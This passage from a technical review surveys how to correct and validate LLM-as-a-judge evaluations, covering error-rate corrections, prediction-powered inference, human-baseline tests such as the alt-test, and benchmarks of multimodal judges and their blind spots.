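apparent rate = 0.90 × true rate + 0.20 × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate, which gives

true rate = (0.41 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.30

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. On the 100 labelled runs, the correction only recovers what people had already found. It is useful for runs that nobody has labelled, such as the weaker agent's, where it gives (0.235 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70 = 0.05.

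With these error rates, the raw pass rate overstates any true rate below two thirds and understates any above it, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time appears to succeed 83% of the time. The measured gap between any two agents is 70% of the true gap.

The correction also magnifies uncertainty, because it divides by 0.70. Suppose the auto-rater passes 41% of 1,000 new runs by the first agent. The corrected estimate is 30%, plus or minus about 11 points at 95% confidence, using Lee and colleagues' variance formula. About two thirds of the variance comes from the false positive rate, which the developer estimated from only 70 failures. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, then spending the rest of the labelling budget on whichever kind of output adds more uncertainty.

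But the 100 human labels alone give 30% plus or minus 9 points, so the correction made the estimate slightly worse. The main attraction of the correction is that a developer can label one agent's runs and reuse the error rates for the next agent.

### When error rates don't carry over

Reusing the error rates is valid only if the auto-rater has the same error rates for each agent. Suppose the weaker agent writes more convincing final reports, and the auto-rater passes 35% of its failed runs instead of 20%. The apparent success rate is then 38%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 25%, five times the true rate.

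*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which correcting a judge's verdicts made a wrong comparison worse. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Using separate error rates for each model removed this confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better.

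Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing error rates. This uses up some of the labels that sharing was supposed to save, and similar values of J don't guarantee that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost tied, their values of J were statistically indistinguishable, yet the shared correction still put Gemma about 9 points behind. An impossible result is a warning sign that is easy to spot. If the auto-rater passes only 15% of a new agent's runs, the formula gives a success rate of −7%. This could be bad luck in a small sample, or it could mean that the old false positive rate of 20% no longer applies.

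### Combining many cheap ratings with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the auto-rater only to adjust them:

estimate = human success rate on labelled runs + λ × (auto-rater's pass rate on new runs − its pass rate on labelled runs)

Suppose the auto-rater passes 45% of 1,000 new runs by the first agent, compared with 41% of the labelled ones. The labelled sample probably had slightly too few successes by chance. With λ = 0.55, the estimate rises from 30% to 30 + 0.55 × 4 ≈ 32%. A version called PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the auto-rater is useless, λ is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

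In the worked example, this narrows the margin of error to about 7 points, compared with 9 for the human labels alone and 11 for the Rogan-Gladen correction. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ was the only method that correctly put Gemma ahead, although it estimated the lead at about 15 points instead of 4.8. But each new agent needs its own human labels. Fiedler shows that adapting PPI++ to share labels between models turns it into the Rogan-Gladen correction.

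A developer with several auto-raters can also learn from the ways they differ. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, assume that a small number of hidden skills explain all the ratings. The capability of model m on prompt p, in the view of rater r, is

Ψ(m, p, r) = Σ (m's level in a skill) × (p's demand for it) × (r's sensitivity to it)

where the sum runs over the skills. Suppose the only skills are spelling and counting. An image model has levels of 2 and 1, and a prompt has demands of 0.5 and 1. If people's sensitivities are 1 and 2, the model's capability in their view is 2 × 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 1 × 2 = 3. For an auto-rater that is bad at counting, with sensitivities of 1 and 0.2, it is only 1.2.

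The method, a form of tensor factorization, first estimates the levels and demands from many auto-rater scores. It then uses the human labels only to estimate people's sensitivities and the cutoffs between their rating categories. Maia Polo and colleagues used ten skills, so there were only ten sensitivities to estimate, and the method needed few human labels.

They tried this on about 1,000 image prompts from Gecko, with four image models and eight auto-raters. They used 10% of the roughly 18,000 human comparisons, or fewer than two per prompt. That was enough to find that Imagen beat Muse on many prompts that ask for text in the picture, and that many of Muse's wins involved counting objects. But all eight auto-raters were the same small Gemini model with different instructions. In simulations, the method did worse when the auto-raters were nearly identical and also matched human judgments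 poorly, so a blind spot shared by all eight could be a problem.

### When pooled labels make a judge look good

All of these calculations treat the human labels as correct. When people disagree, combining their labels into a majority vote or a median can make an auto-rater look better than a human rater even if it isn't.

Suppose three people each judge a run correctly 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 74.5% of runs. Their majority vote is right 94% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong. An auto-rater that is also right 85% of the time, with independent mistakes, will agree with the majority on about 81% of runs. It seems to beat people by six points, although it is only as accurate as each of them. A fairer test compares the auto-rater with a person whose own label is left out of the vote.

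He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, did this for three existing sets of ratings from software engineering: 1,163 code summaries with three raters each, 400 commit messages (notes that describe a change to code) with six, and 124 code snippets with nine. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. On the readability of the snippets, the judge Mistral Large had an agreement of 0.28 with the median human rating, while people had an agreement of only 0.23 with each other. But when one person was left out and compared with the median of the rest, the agreement was 0.40. By that comparison the judge did worse than a person, though with so few snippets the difference could be chance.

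He and colleagues also separated the items that people agreed on from the contested ones. When people rated how well commit messages explained the reason for a change, half of the messages were contested. On that half, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, well above the 0.40 agreement between people. When one person's ratings were left out of the pooled label, that person's agreement with it was 0.57, which wasn't significantly different from GPT-4's.

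Even a left-out human rater isn't a fair baseline if the same ratings decide which items count as contested. On the Java summaries where all three raters disagreed about how well the content was covered, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.45 and a left-out person 0.02. This gap is not good evidence that GPT-4-turbo is superhuman, because the summaries were selected for disagreement among these three people, without regard to GPT-4-turbo's scores. To check the effect of this kind of selection, He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place and picked the summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. The person appeared to beat the human baseline by 0.48, while GPT-4-turbo beat it by only 0.26 on the same summaries.

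Across all items, the original judges scored below the left-out person in all nine comparisons. Replacing them with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 didn't consistently improve the results. For developers who need a single number, He and colleagues propose a score on which random grading gets 0 and people get 1, with more weight on items where people agree. In their example, a summary that three people rate 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, one rated 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67, and one rated 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of 0.

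### Can the auto-rater replace a person?

Kappa doesn't come with a pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a procedure that gives a yes or no, known as the alt-test. It needs at least three people and typically 50 to 100 labelled items:

1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, check whether the auto-rater or the left-out person is closer to the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
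3. Calculate the share of items on which the auto-rater did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the auto-rater.
4. Test whether the auto-rater's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. Repeat this for each person. After a correction for running several tests, the auto-rater passes if it wins against at least half of them.

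The allowance reflects the lower cost of a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Suppose the auto-rater does at least as well as an expert on 80% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the auto-rater on 90%. The expert's 10-point lead is within the 20-point allowance, so the auto-rater wins if there are enough items. Passing therefore means that the auto-rater is good enough given its lower cost, which is a weaker claim than that it is as good as an expert. An auto-rater can also fail simply because there were too few items.

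Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with some prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the chatbot test on which GPT-4 had agreed with people more than 80% of the time. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models they tested passed on colour features but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders. A developer who cares about several qualities should test the auto-rater on each one separately.

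The alt-test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the auto-rater's, and measures how much the panel's agreement (alpha) changes. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) can rise by up to a tenth, so if the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel's can fall to 0.56. The test repeats this on hundreds of random resamples, and the auto-rater passes if it stays within the margin in at least 95% of them.

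With the best prompt for each judge, auto-raters passed the test in 95 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. One dataset of small photographs had known correct answers, so the test itself could be checked. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

The test means little when people barely agree, because their agreement can hardly fall any further. In simulations, a random rater started to pass once human agreement (alpha) fell below 0.1. Alpha was 0.12 for preferences between generated images, 0.04 for videos and 0.01 for synthetic speech, so a pass on the videos or speech shows almost nothing. Omar, Dror and colleagues recommend raising human agreement to at least 0.2 before running the test.

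Overall agreement with people can hide changes in an auto-rater's labels, and whether it passes can also depend on which people it is compared with. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026), thirteen models labelled how literally 200 sentences used phrases such as "kick the bucket". Attaching an image that the models had been told to ignore changed about 20% of their labels, but agreement with people stayed at about 54% because the gains and losses cancelled out. At the allowance recommended for each group of annotators, no model passed the alt-test against three who knew the study's design, while two models passed against three who didn't.

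### Rewording the rubric

Changing the rubric can greatly affect how well an auto-rater agrees with human raters. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both old models now, on student essays and on chatbots' answers to instructions. The human scores came from the original rubrics, and only the auto-rater's rubric changed.

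They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs of items that both raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They avoided kappa because auto-raters often use a narrower or shifted part of the scale, which kappa would count as disagreement even if the auto-rater put the items in exactly the same order as the human raters.

Asking one question at a time had the largest effect. For the chatbot answers, the rubric was a list of yes/no questions about each requirement. GPT-4o's tau was 0.17 when it answered all the questions in one call and 0.46 when each had its own call. Llama's results were almost the same. In a single call, the models leaned heavily towards "yes". Developers who batch a checklist's questions to save compute may therefore lose a lot of accuracy, though Huynh and colleagues tested only text.

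Adding three scored examples and more context raised GPT-4o's tau on word choice in one set of essays from 0.45 to 0.55, but lowered Llama's from 0.55 to 0.51. Splitting a judgment into parts didn't reliably help either. For the chatbot answers, asking GPT-4o for one overall score gave a tau of 0.54, compared with 0.46 for separate questions. Huynh and colleagues suggest this is because scoring by the share of "yes" answers gives every requirement the same weight, while people care about some more than others.

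A developer who edits the rubric or switches to a new judge model has to measure the auto-rater's error rates again, preferably on fresh labels. If the developer tries twenty wordings of the rubric on the same 100 runs and keeps the one with the highest kappa, that kappa will be partly due to chance.

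## How closely do auto-raters match people on multimodal outputs?

Published results range from 97% agreement with a human grader to a rank correlation below zero. Much of this spread comes from differences between the tasks. Checking a written answer against a stored one is far easier than deciding which of two posters looks better, and people often disagree with each other about the posters too.

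### Grading against a known answer

*MemEye* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement. The benchmark tests whether an agent retains details of pictures from earlier in a long conversation. The agent answers in text, and GPT-5.2 compares the answer with a stored correct one. To check GPT-5.2, one person accepted or rejected 72 answers without knowing which system had written them. Excluding one borderline case, GPT-5.2 agreed with the person on 69 of 71 answers (97.2%, Cohen's kappa 0.94).

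However, GPT-5.2 never received the images. The result shows that the model can detect when two short texts mean the same thing, but it is little evidence of how well the model would judge an image.

*MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models point out flaws in a question, such as a text that contradicts its picture. A panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the responses, and three graduate students graded 180 of them with the same rubric. The panel's kappa with the students' majority vote was 0.77 on whether a response pointed out the flaw at all, 0.71 on whether it identified the right cause, and 0.67 on whether it offered a useful remedy. The students' agreement with each other was 0.79, 0.75 and 0.72 on the same criteria. Both sets of figures fell as the criteria moved from fact towards opinion. The panel came close to the human figures, though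 comparing it with a majority vote inflates its figures a little.

Without an answer key, a judge can struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) built VURB, a benchmark of 2,100 pairs of written answers to questions about videos, with one right answer in each pair. Both answers include long reasoning and are similar in length, so the judge can't rely on picking the longer one. GPT-5.2 chose the right answer in 62.9% of pairs, not far above the 50% it would get by guessing. The best result was 63.8%, from VideoDRM, a scorer that Wei and colleagues trained for the purpose.

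The same model, GPT-5.2, got 97% in one test and 63% in the other. Probably the most important difference between the tests is that in VURB the judge has to work out from the video which answer is correct. VURB also doesn't quite measure agreement with people, since its labels come from answer keys rather than anyone's preferences. The score also depends on the voting rule. Wei and colleagues took the majority of eight votes per pair, and with only two votes GPT-5.2's accuracy was 52.8%.

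### Choosing between two open-ended outputs

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2; Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, January 2026) is the largest recent test on generated images. It contains 1,000 pairs of outputs for each of four tasks: making an image from text, editing images, producing documents that mix text and images, and reasoning about pictures. The outputs came from 23 models and agents. Three professional annotators rated every pair in the first three tasks. For visual reasoning, each pair matched an output that had the right answer and sound reasoning with one that had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning, and the first was counted as better.

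These are the percentages of verdicts on which five judges picked the better output:

| Judge | Text to image | Image editing | Mixed text and images | Visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 |

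Older methods did worse. On the text-to-image task, VQAScore was right 58.3% of the time and CLIPScore 51.0%, which is about chance. People agreed with each other on 95% to 96% of pairs in the first three tasks.

That gap of about 20 points between people and Gemini 3 Pro comes partly from how Hu and colleagues chose the pairs. They first had nine models judge each pair in both orders, and dropped any pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts matched. This removed easy pairs, which presumably lowered the judges' scores. After people rated the remaining pairs, Hu and colleagues also dropped those on which the raters disagreed widely or had no clear preference. This left only about half of the rated pairs and raised the human figure. On a random sample of pairs, the judges would probably score higher and people lower.

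The first filter may also exaggerate Gemini 3 Pro's lead. The nine models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro. The filter kept only pairs on which some of the nine dissented, which puts those nine at a disadvantage. Gemini 3 Pro leads by only one to four points on the three tasks with this filter. Its nine-point lead on visual reasoning is more convincing because Hu and colleagues didn't use the filter there.

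*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, October 2025), by contrast, involved no such selection for consensus. The benchmark covers professional tasks from 44 occupations, with deliverables such as slide decks, spreadsheets and videos. Experts in each occupation compared AI deliverables with a professional's work without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so OpenAI, which runs the benchmark, trained a model to make them instead. On the 220 public tasks, this grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

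GDPval's grader thus scores lower than Gemini 3 Pro does on MMRB2, but only five points below people. A better grader also couldn't score much higher. If two experts agree on 71% of pairs, even a perfect grader, which always picks what most experts prefer, can match an individual expert on at most about 82% of them (ignoring ties). OpenAI still recommends human experts for GDPval and doesn't offer automated grades for all of the public tasks.

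### Grading one output at a time

A judge that grades a single output has to decide what standard is high enough to pass. *Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) tested this in May 2026 with requests that call for several kinds of output. In one, a user wants a video of crochet patterns, still images for reference and the pronunciation of "crochet". Three models answered the requests using tools that make images, audio and video. Gemini 3 Flash then graded each part of the reply against a list of criteria and passed a part only if it met all of them. Human annotators graded the same outputs without the list.

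On 1,499 outputs, Gemini 3 Flash and the annotators agreed 70.8% of the time, with a Scott's pi of 0.41:

| Medium | Agreement | Scott's pi | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 74.4% | 0.31 | 281 |
| Audio | 73.6% | 0.45 | 284 |
| Text | 70.9% | 0.34 | 519 |
| Images | 66.5% | 0.28 | 415 |

Video has the highest percentage agreement but a lower pi than audio. The two video figures together imply that one verdict, either pass or fail, makes up about three quarters of verdicts on videos, so two graders would often agree by chance. The overall pi is higher than the pi for three of the four media because pass rates differ between media. A grader that knew only how often each medium passes would still have an overall pi above zero.

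Requiring an output to meet every criterion explains little of the disagreement, since the best alternative threshold raised agreement only to 73.2%. Patel and colleagues also examined a small sample of the disagreements. When Gemini 3 Flash failed an output that a person had passed, the usual problem was the list of criteria, because an open-ended request can have more good answers than a list allows for. Most of the outputs that Gemini 3 Flash passed but a person failed were edits that had drifted too far from the original image or video. Gemini 3 Flash had received the original, so it had the information to catch these errors.

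Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much bigger difference between media in *EnterpriseClawBench*, which takes its tasks from real sessions in which employees of an AI startup asked an agent for reports, spreadsheets, slides and web pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded text outputs from their text and visual outputs from screenshots. People then scored 24 outputs of each kind. On text outputs, the average score was 0.48 from people and 0.50 from Claude, with a rank correlation of 0.79. On visual outputs, the average was 0.67 from people and 0.49 from Claude, with a rank correlation of −0.26.

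The 24 visual outputs are too few to show that Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to rate slides and spreadsheets higher when people liked them less, as the negative correlation would suggest. A rough 95% interval for that correlation runs from −0.60 to 0.16, which includes zero. The interval for text runs from 0.57 to 0.91, so the difference between text and visual work is very unlikely to be chance.

Zhong and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regrade 1,428 visual cases, and its scores correlated at 0.87 with Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Two auto-raters can therefore agree closely with each other while at least one disagrees with people. A developer who checks one auto-rater only against another could easily miss that disagreement.

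### Judging a hundred hours of video

Most tests of video judges use clips of a few minutes. *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, September 2026) tested 17 judges on collections of YouTube videos, each collection about 100 hours long. Every question depends on two separate parts of a collection. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a correct answer and four worse ones, with visual errors of increasing severity, such as a wrong colour or gesture. The judge picks the better of two of these answers. The benchmark has 630 such pairs, and people agreed with the intended choice on 93.0% of a sample of 152.

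Gemini 3.7 Flash was the best judge, at 75.4%, followed by Qwen 3.8 Max at 73.9% and GPT-5.6 Terra at 72.5%. Most of the small open models and three models trained specifically as judges (48% to 53%) scored close to chance.

No judge could take in 100 hours of video, so Islam and Song used a search system to pick 128 frames that seemed relevant to the question, along with the nearby sound or transcript. The search system often picked the wrong frames, so the scores measure its performance as much as the judges'. It ranked both of the necessary segments, each 10 to 30 minutes long, in its top ten for only 37.9% of questions. When Qwen 3.7 Flash was given frames from only the two necessary segments, its accuracy rose from 67.5% to 73.6%. Islam and Song also examined 100 pairs that the four strongest judges had got wrong. In about 61% of them, the search had missed the deciding evidence, and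 in another 15% it had found the right half-minute but the sampled frames missed the moment. The judge misread a frame that showed the answer in only about 6%.

The scores may also overstate how much the judges rely on the video. Gemini 3.7 Flash still scored 71.0% when its 128 frames were evenly spaced, about one every 47 minutes. At that spacing it would rarely have received the deciding moment, so it must often have picked the better answer from the wording or by luck. Islam and Song tried to prevent this by having two models rank each set of five answers from the text alone and rejecting the set if both recovered the intended order. But a model that failed to put all five answers in order could still guess correctly between two of them.

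### Comparing the figures

| Study | Sample | Judge | Result | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues, October 2025 | Pairs of deliverables from 220 work tasks | OpenAI's trained grader | 66% | 71% between experts |
| Hu and colleagues, January 2026 | 4,000 pairs of outputs with images | Gemini 3 Pro | 74% to 80% by task | 95% to 96% between annotators, after filtering |
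| Patel and colleagues, May 2026 | 1,499 outputs, pass or fail | Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8%, pi 0.41 | – |
| Zhong and colleagues, 2026 | 24 text and 24 visual work products | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Rank correlation 0.79 for text, −0.26 for visual | – |
| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | 71 short answers, with a stored answer | GPT-5.2 | 97.2%, kappa 0.94 | One annotator |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | 180 responses to flawed questions | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 together | 78%, kappa 0.71 | Kappa 0.76 between annotators |
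| Wei and colleagues, 2026 | 2,100 pairs of answers about videos | GPT-5.2 | 62.9% | Labels from answer keys |
| Islam and Song, September 2026 | 630 pairs of answers about 100-hour collections | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.4% | 93.0% on 152 pairs |

The percentages in the table aren't all on the same scale. Guessing gets 50% on a two-way choice, so Gemini 3 Pro's average of 76.3% on MMRB2 is about 53% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. A two-way choice also doesn't measure how strict a judge is, so it wouldn't show that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored visual work 0.17 lower on average than people did.

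Accuracy also depends on how similar the two candidates are. In 57% of MMRB2's pairs, both outputs came from the same model, so the differences tend to be small. On text to image, Gemini 3 Pro judged 70.4% of these pairs correctly, compared with 79.7% of pairs from different models. In PlaylistEval's more controlled test, two weak judges also became steadily more accurate as the difference in severity between the errors grew. A judge is therefore likely to be less accurate when picking the best of several attempts by one model than when comparing different models.

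These figures will soon be out of date. GPT-4o averaged 59.7% on MMRB2, and Gemini 3 Pro, released about a year and a half later, reached 76.3%. The newest judge in the table, Gemini 3.7 Flash, came out in August 2026. Later models may well do better, but a developer would have to test them on the outputs it wants to rate.

### Ranking systems and judging single outputs

A leaderboard only has to put systems in the right order, and a judge can do that while making many mistakes on single outputs. Suppose people prefer image model A to image model B on 60% of prompts. A judge agrees with people on 70% of prompts, and its mistakes are random. It will pick A in

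0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.54

or 54% of comparisons. The judge makes A's lead look smaller, but A is still ahead. With 100 prompts, A would come out on top only about 79% of the time, because the small lead could disappear by chance. With 1,000 prompts, it would do so more than 99% of the time. This is how GenArena's judge could be wrong on about a third of pairs and still produce a ranking close to that of human voters.

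The calculation fails if the mistakes favour one system. Suppose the judge likes B's style, so it agrees with people on 60% of the prompts where they prefer A and on 80% of those where they prefer B. Its overall agreement is 68%, almost the same as before. But it now picks A in only

0.60 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.44

or 44% of comparisons, so B comes first. More prompts would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

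Real judges make mistakes of this kind. Some of MMRB2's visual reasoning pairs compare an answer that includes images with a text-only answer. GPT-5 judged 88% of these pairs correctly when the answer with images was better, but only 39% when the text-only answer was better. On a leaderboard, this would help any system that adds more images, whether or not they improve the answer. Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't solve the problem, since Hu and colleagues found that taking the majority of nine verdicts raised accuracy by about one point at most.

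A developer has to compare a judge's ranking of systems directly with people's ranking to find out whether the two match. Some studies compare judges with other judges instead. Li and colleagues ranked 14 models using three judges, then recalculated the ranking, leaving out any judge from the same family as the model being graded. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.97. This suggests that favouritism within model families had little effect on the ranking, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all three judges share.

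Accuracy on single outputs matters more when the judge chooses what a user receives. Hu and colleagues had judges pick the best of eight outputs for each prompt. When GPT-5 chose, the image model FLUX improved from 73% to 79% on one benchmark, and GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of visual reasoning questions rose from 32% to 45%. Judges with higher MMRB2 scores generally produced larger gains, with correlations above 0.8, but the comparison included only seven judges. *Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar link for judges that handle text, audio and images together. The correlation between benchmark scores and later performance was 0.94 on tasks like those in the benchmark, but 0.72 on unfamiliar ones.

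## Why do multimodal auto-raters make mistakes?

Agreement figures show how often an auto-rater differs from people, but not what it got wrong. To find out, researchers introduce one known error into a good output and check whether the score falls. For example, they might change "a dalmatian" to "a labrador" in the caption "a dalmatian sitting on the grass". If both captions get the same score, the auto-rater either missed the error or gave it no weight. This method doesn't require human quality ratings, though people still have to confirm that each alteration makes the output worse.

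### Planting errors

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan et al., April 2026) used this method to build a benchmark called FOCUS. Gemini models wrote good answers to questions about images and generated good images from prompts. The models then altered both, for example by changing a red car to a blue one or making a shadow point towards the light. The benchmark contains 4,089 of these alterations, which human reviewers checked. About 3,100 are errors, and the other 992 are harmless changes, such as paraphrases, that shouldn't affect the score.

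The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 397B. The table shows the share of alterations that did not change the judgment, as a range across the judges. A perfect judge would get 0% on errors and 100% on harmless changes.

| Form of judgment | Errors in text about images | Harmless changes to text | Errors in generated images | Harmless changes to images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
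| Pointwise, plain | 32–44% | 43–50% | 46–55% | 55–68% |
| Pointwise, named axes | 25–33% | 26–43% | 33–47% | 43–60% |
| Against a reference | 15–22% | 17–26% | 22–30% | 30–36% |
| Pairwise, named axes | 12–16% | 12–22% | 18–26% | 11–19% |

The axes are qualities such as completeness or visual grounding, and the judge gives a separate score or verdict on each. In the reference row, the judge could compare each altered output with the original. The figures in that row are the share of altered outputs that got full marks.

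With plain pointwise scoring, 32% to 44% of text errors and 46% to 55% of image errors left the score unchanged. Scoring along named axes caught more errors, while a general rubric without axes mostly did not help. Pairwise comparison along named axes reduced missed errors to 12% to 16% for text and 18% to 26% for images, which supports GenArena's argument for pairwise comparison.

The judges' reactions to harmless changes make this gain less impressive. On text, pairwise judges reacted to harmless changes almost as often as to real errors, and on images all four reacted to harmless changes more often than to real errors. They nearly always preferred one of two equally good outputs. Some apparent error detection may therefore be a preference for the unaltered version, whatever the alteration. The altered images had all been through an extra round of editing, which could have left traces that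 a judge can detect. The tendency to pick a winner also makes these judges less reliable for checking whether two models are equally good.

Pointwise scores have a similar problem. Harmless changes to text altered 50% to 57% of plain scores, and real errors altered 56% to 68%, so a changed score is weak evidence that the judge found the error. FOCUS also counts any change in score as a detection, even an increase. The true miss rate for pointwise scoring is therefore probably higher than the table shows.

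In generated images, violations of physics and common sense were the hardest errors to catch, and clashes of style or theme were the easiest. More reasoning did not reliably help. When Khan and colleagues increased the reasoning effort, pointwise scores for text improved. But for images the medium setting did best, and pairwise judges generally did worse at the highest setting.

The Gemini judge sometimes named an error in its explanation without lowering the score. This happened more in pointwise scoring than in pairwise comparison. Khan and colleagues found these cases by having another model read the explanations. Counting these cases as detections improved the results only slightly, so most of the missed errors don't appear in the explanations either.

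Identifying the kind of error is harder still. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*VIABLE*, 2026) planted errors in answers that describe video clips for blind and partially sighted people, who often can't check the answers. Each judge had to say which of 12 kinds of error an answer contained, and could name two. GPT-5.4, the best of the seven judges, named the right kind 52.6% of the time. Even the two strongest judges had trouble with missing evidence, internal contradictions and failures to ask for clarification.

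Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL 8B on 10,000 examples did little to fix this, raising its accuracy on one set of clips from 23.7% to 23.9%. Zhao and colleagues had more success with a guided procedure that checks for one group of faults at a time and uses separate tools to detect objects and estimate distances. The procedure raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points for Qwen3-VL 8B and by 2 to 6 points for GPT-5.4, but took five to nine times as long.

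### Judging without the image

Removing the image altogether is a more drastic test. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tests 26 models as judges on 1,804 samples, using nine kinds of change to the question or the image. The judge scores an answer from 1 to 10, then scores the same answer again after the change. Five of the changes should lower the score: blacking out the image, deleting the question, doing both, swapping in an unrelated image, and swapping in an unrelated question. The other four, such as flipping the image or adding a description of it to the question, should not affect the score.

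For the changes that should lower the score, the measure is

Bias-Deviation = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) ÷ (y − 1)

where y is the original score and ŷ is the score after the change. The average leaves out answers that scored 1 to begin with, because their scores can't fall. If an answer's score drops from 9 to 8 when the image is blacked out, its value is (9 − 8) ÷ (9 − 1) = 1/8, or 0.125. A drop from 9 to 1 would give 1, and a rise counts as 0. Despite the name, a high value is good.

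Most judges evidently check that an answer fits the question, but many don't check that it fits the picture. When the image was blacked out, Gemini 3 Pro's Bias-Deviation was 0.91, Claude Opus 4.5's was 0.68, and GPT-5.1's was 0.19. For an answer that started at 9, Gemini 3 Pro's figure corresponds to a drop of about 7 points and GPT-5.1's to a drop of about 1.5. When the image was replaced with an unrelated one, Gemini 3 Pro's Bias-Deviation was 0.96 and GPT-5.1's was 0.30. When the question was unrelated instead, GPT-5.1 got a perfect 1.0, and the average across all judges was 0.98.

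When a judge still gives a high score after the image is replaced, it is debatable whether the judge is wrong or is assessing something different. In one sample, the task was to add up figures from a financial report and compare the total with the reported budget. Lee and colleagues replaced the report with a photograph of elephants. The judge's output stated that the picture was unrelated and that this didn't matter, and the judge graded the answer on whether its arithmetic was consistent. On the second view, the judge is assessing the reasoning because it can't assess anything else.

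That defence looks reasonable for some samples. In one, the question is whether a logistics building is more likely to have walls of brick or smooth metal, and the answer given is metal, mainly because large warehouses usually have metal cladding. This reasoning is sensible even without the photograph, so a judge could fairly take off only a point or two.

Lee and colleagues tested whether judges score answers about blacked-out images because they have no way to decline. They let three judges reply "N/A" when they couldn't evaluate an answer. GPT-5 mini did so for 87% of samples when both the question and the image were missing, 52% when only the question was missing, and just 9% when only the image was blacked out. On the samples it still scored, its Bias-Deviation was 0.12, compared with 0.11 without the option. The lack of a way to decline therefore explains very little of its result on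 blacked-out images.

Either way, the high scores mislead developers, who will take them as evidence that the answers match the pictures. If a software bug stopped images from reaching a judge like GPT-5.1, its scores would fall so little that developers might not notice. They can easily check for this by regrading a few dozen outputs with the images blacked out.

Better instructions help somewhat. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to inspect the question, image and answer one by one before scoring, its Bias-Deviation on blacked-out images rose from 0.11 to 0.37. But it got worse at penalising answers to unrelated questions, falling from nearly 1.0 to 0.85, and its scores became slightly less stable under changes that should make no difference. Reasoning also helped more here than in FOCUS. Turning on reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.54 to 0.68 on blacked-out images, although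 Qwen3-VL 8B got worse.

### Preferring the answer that says more

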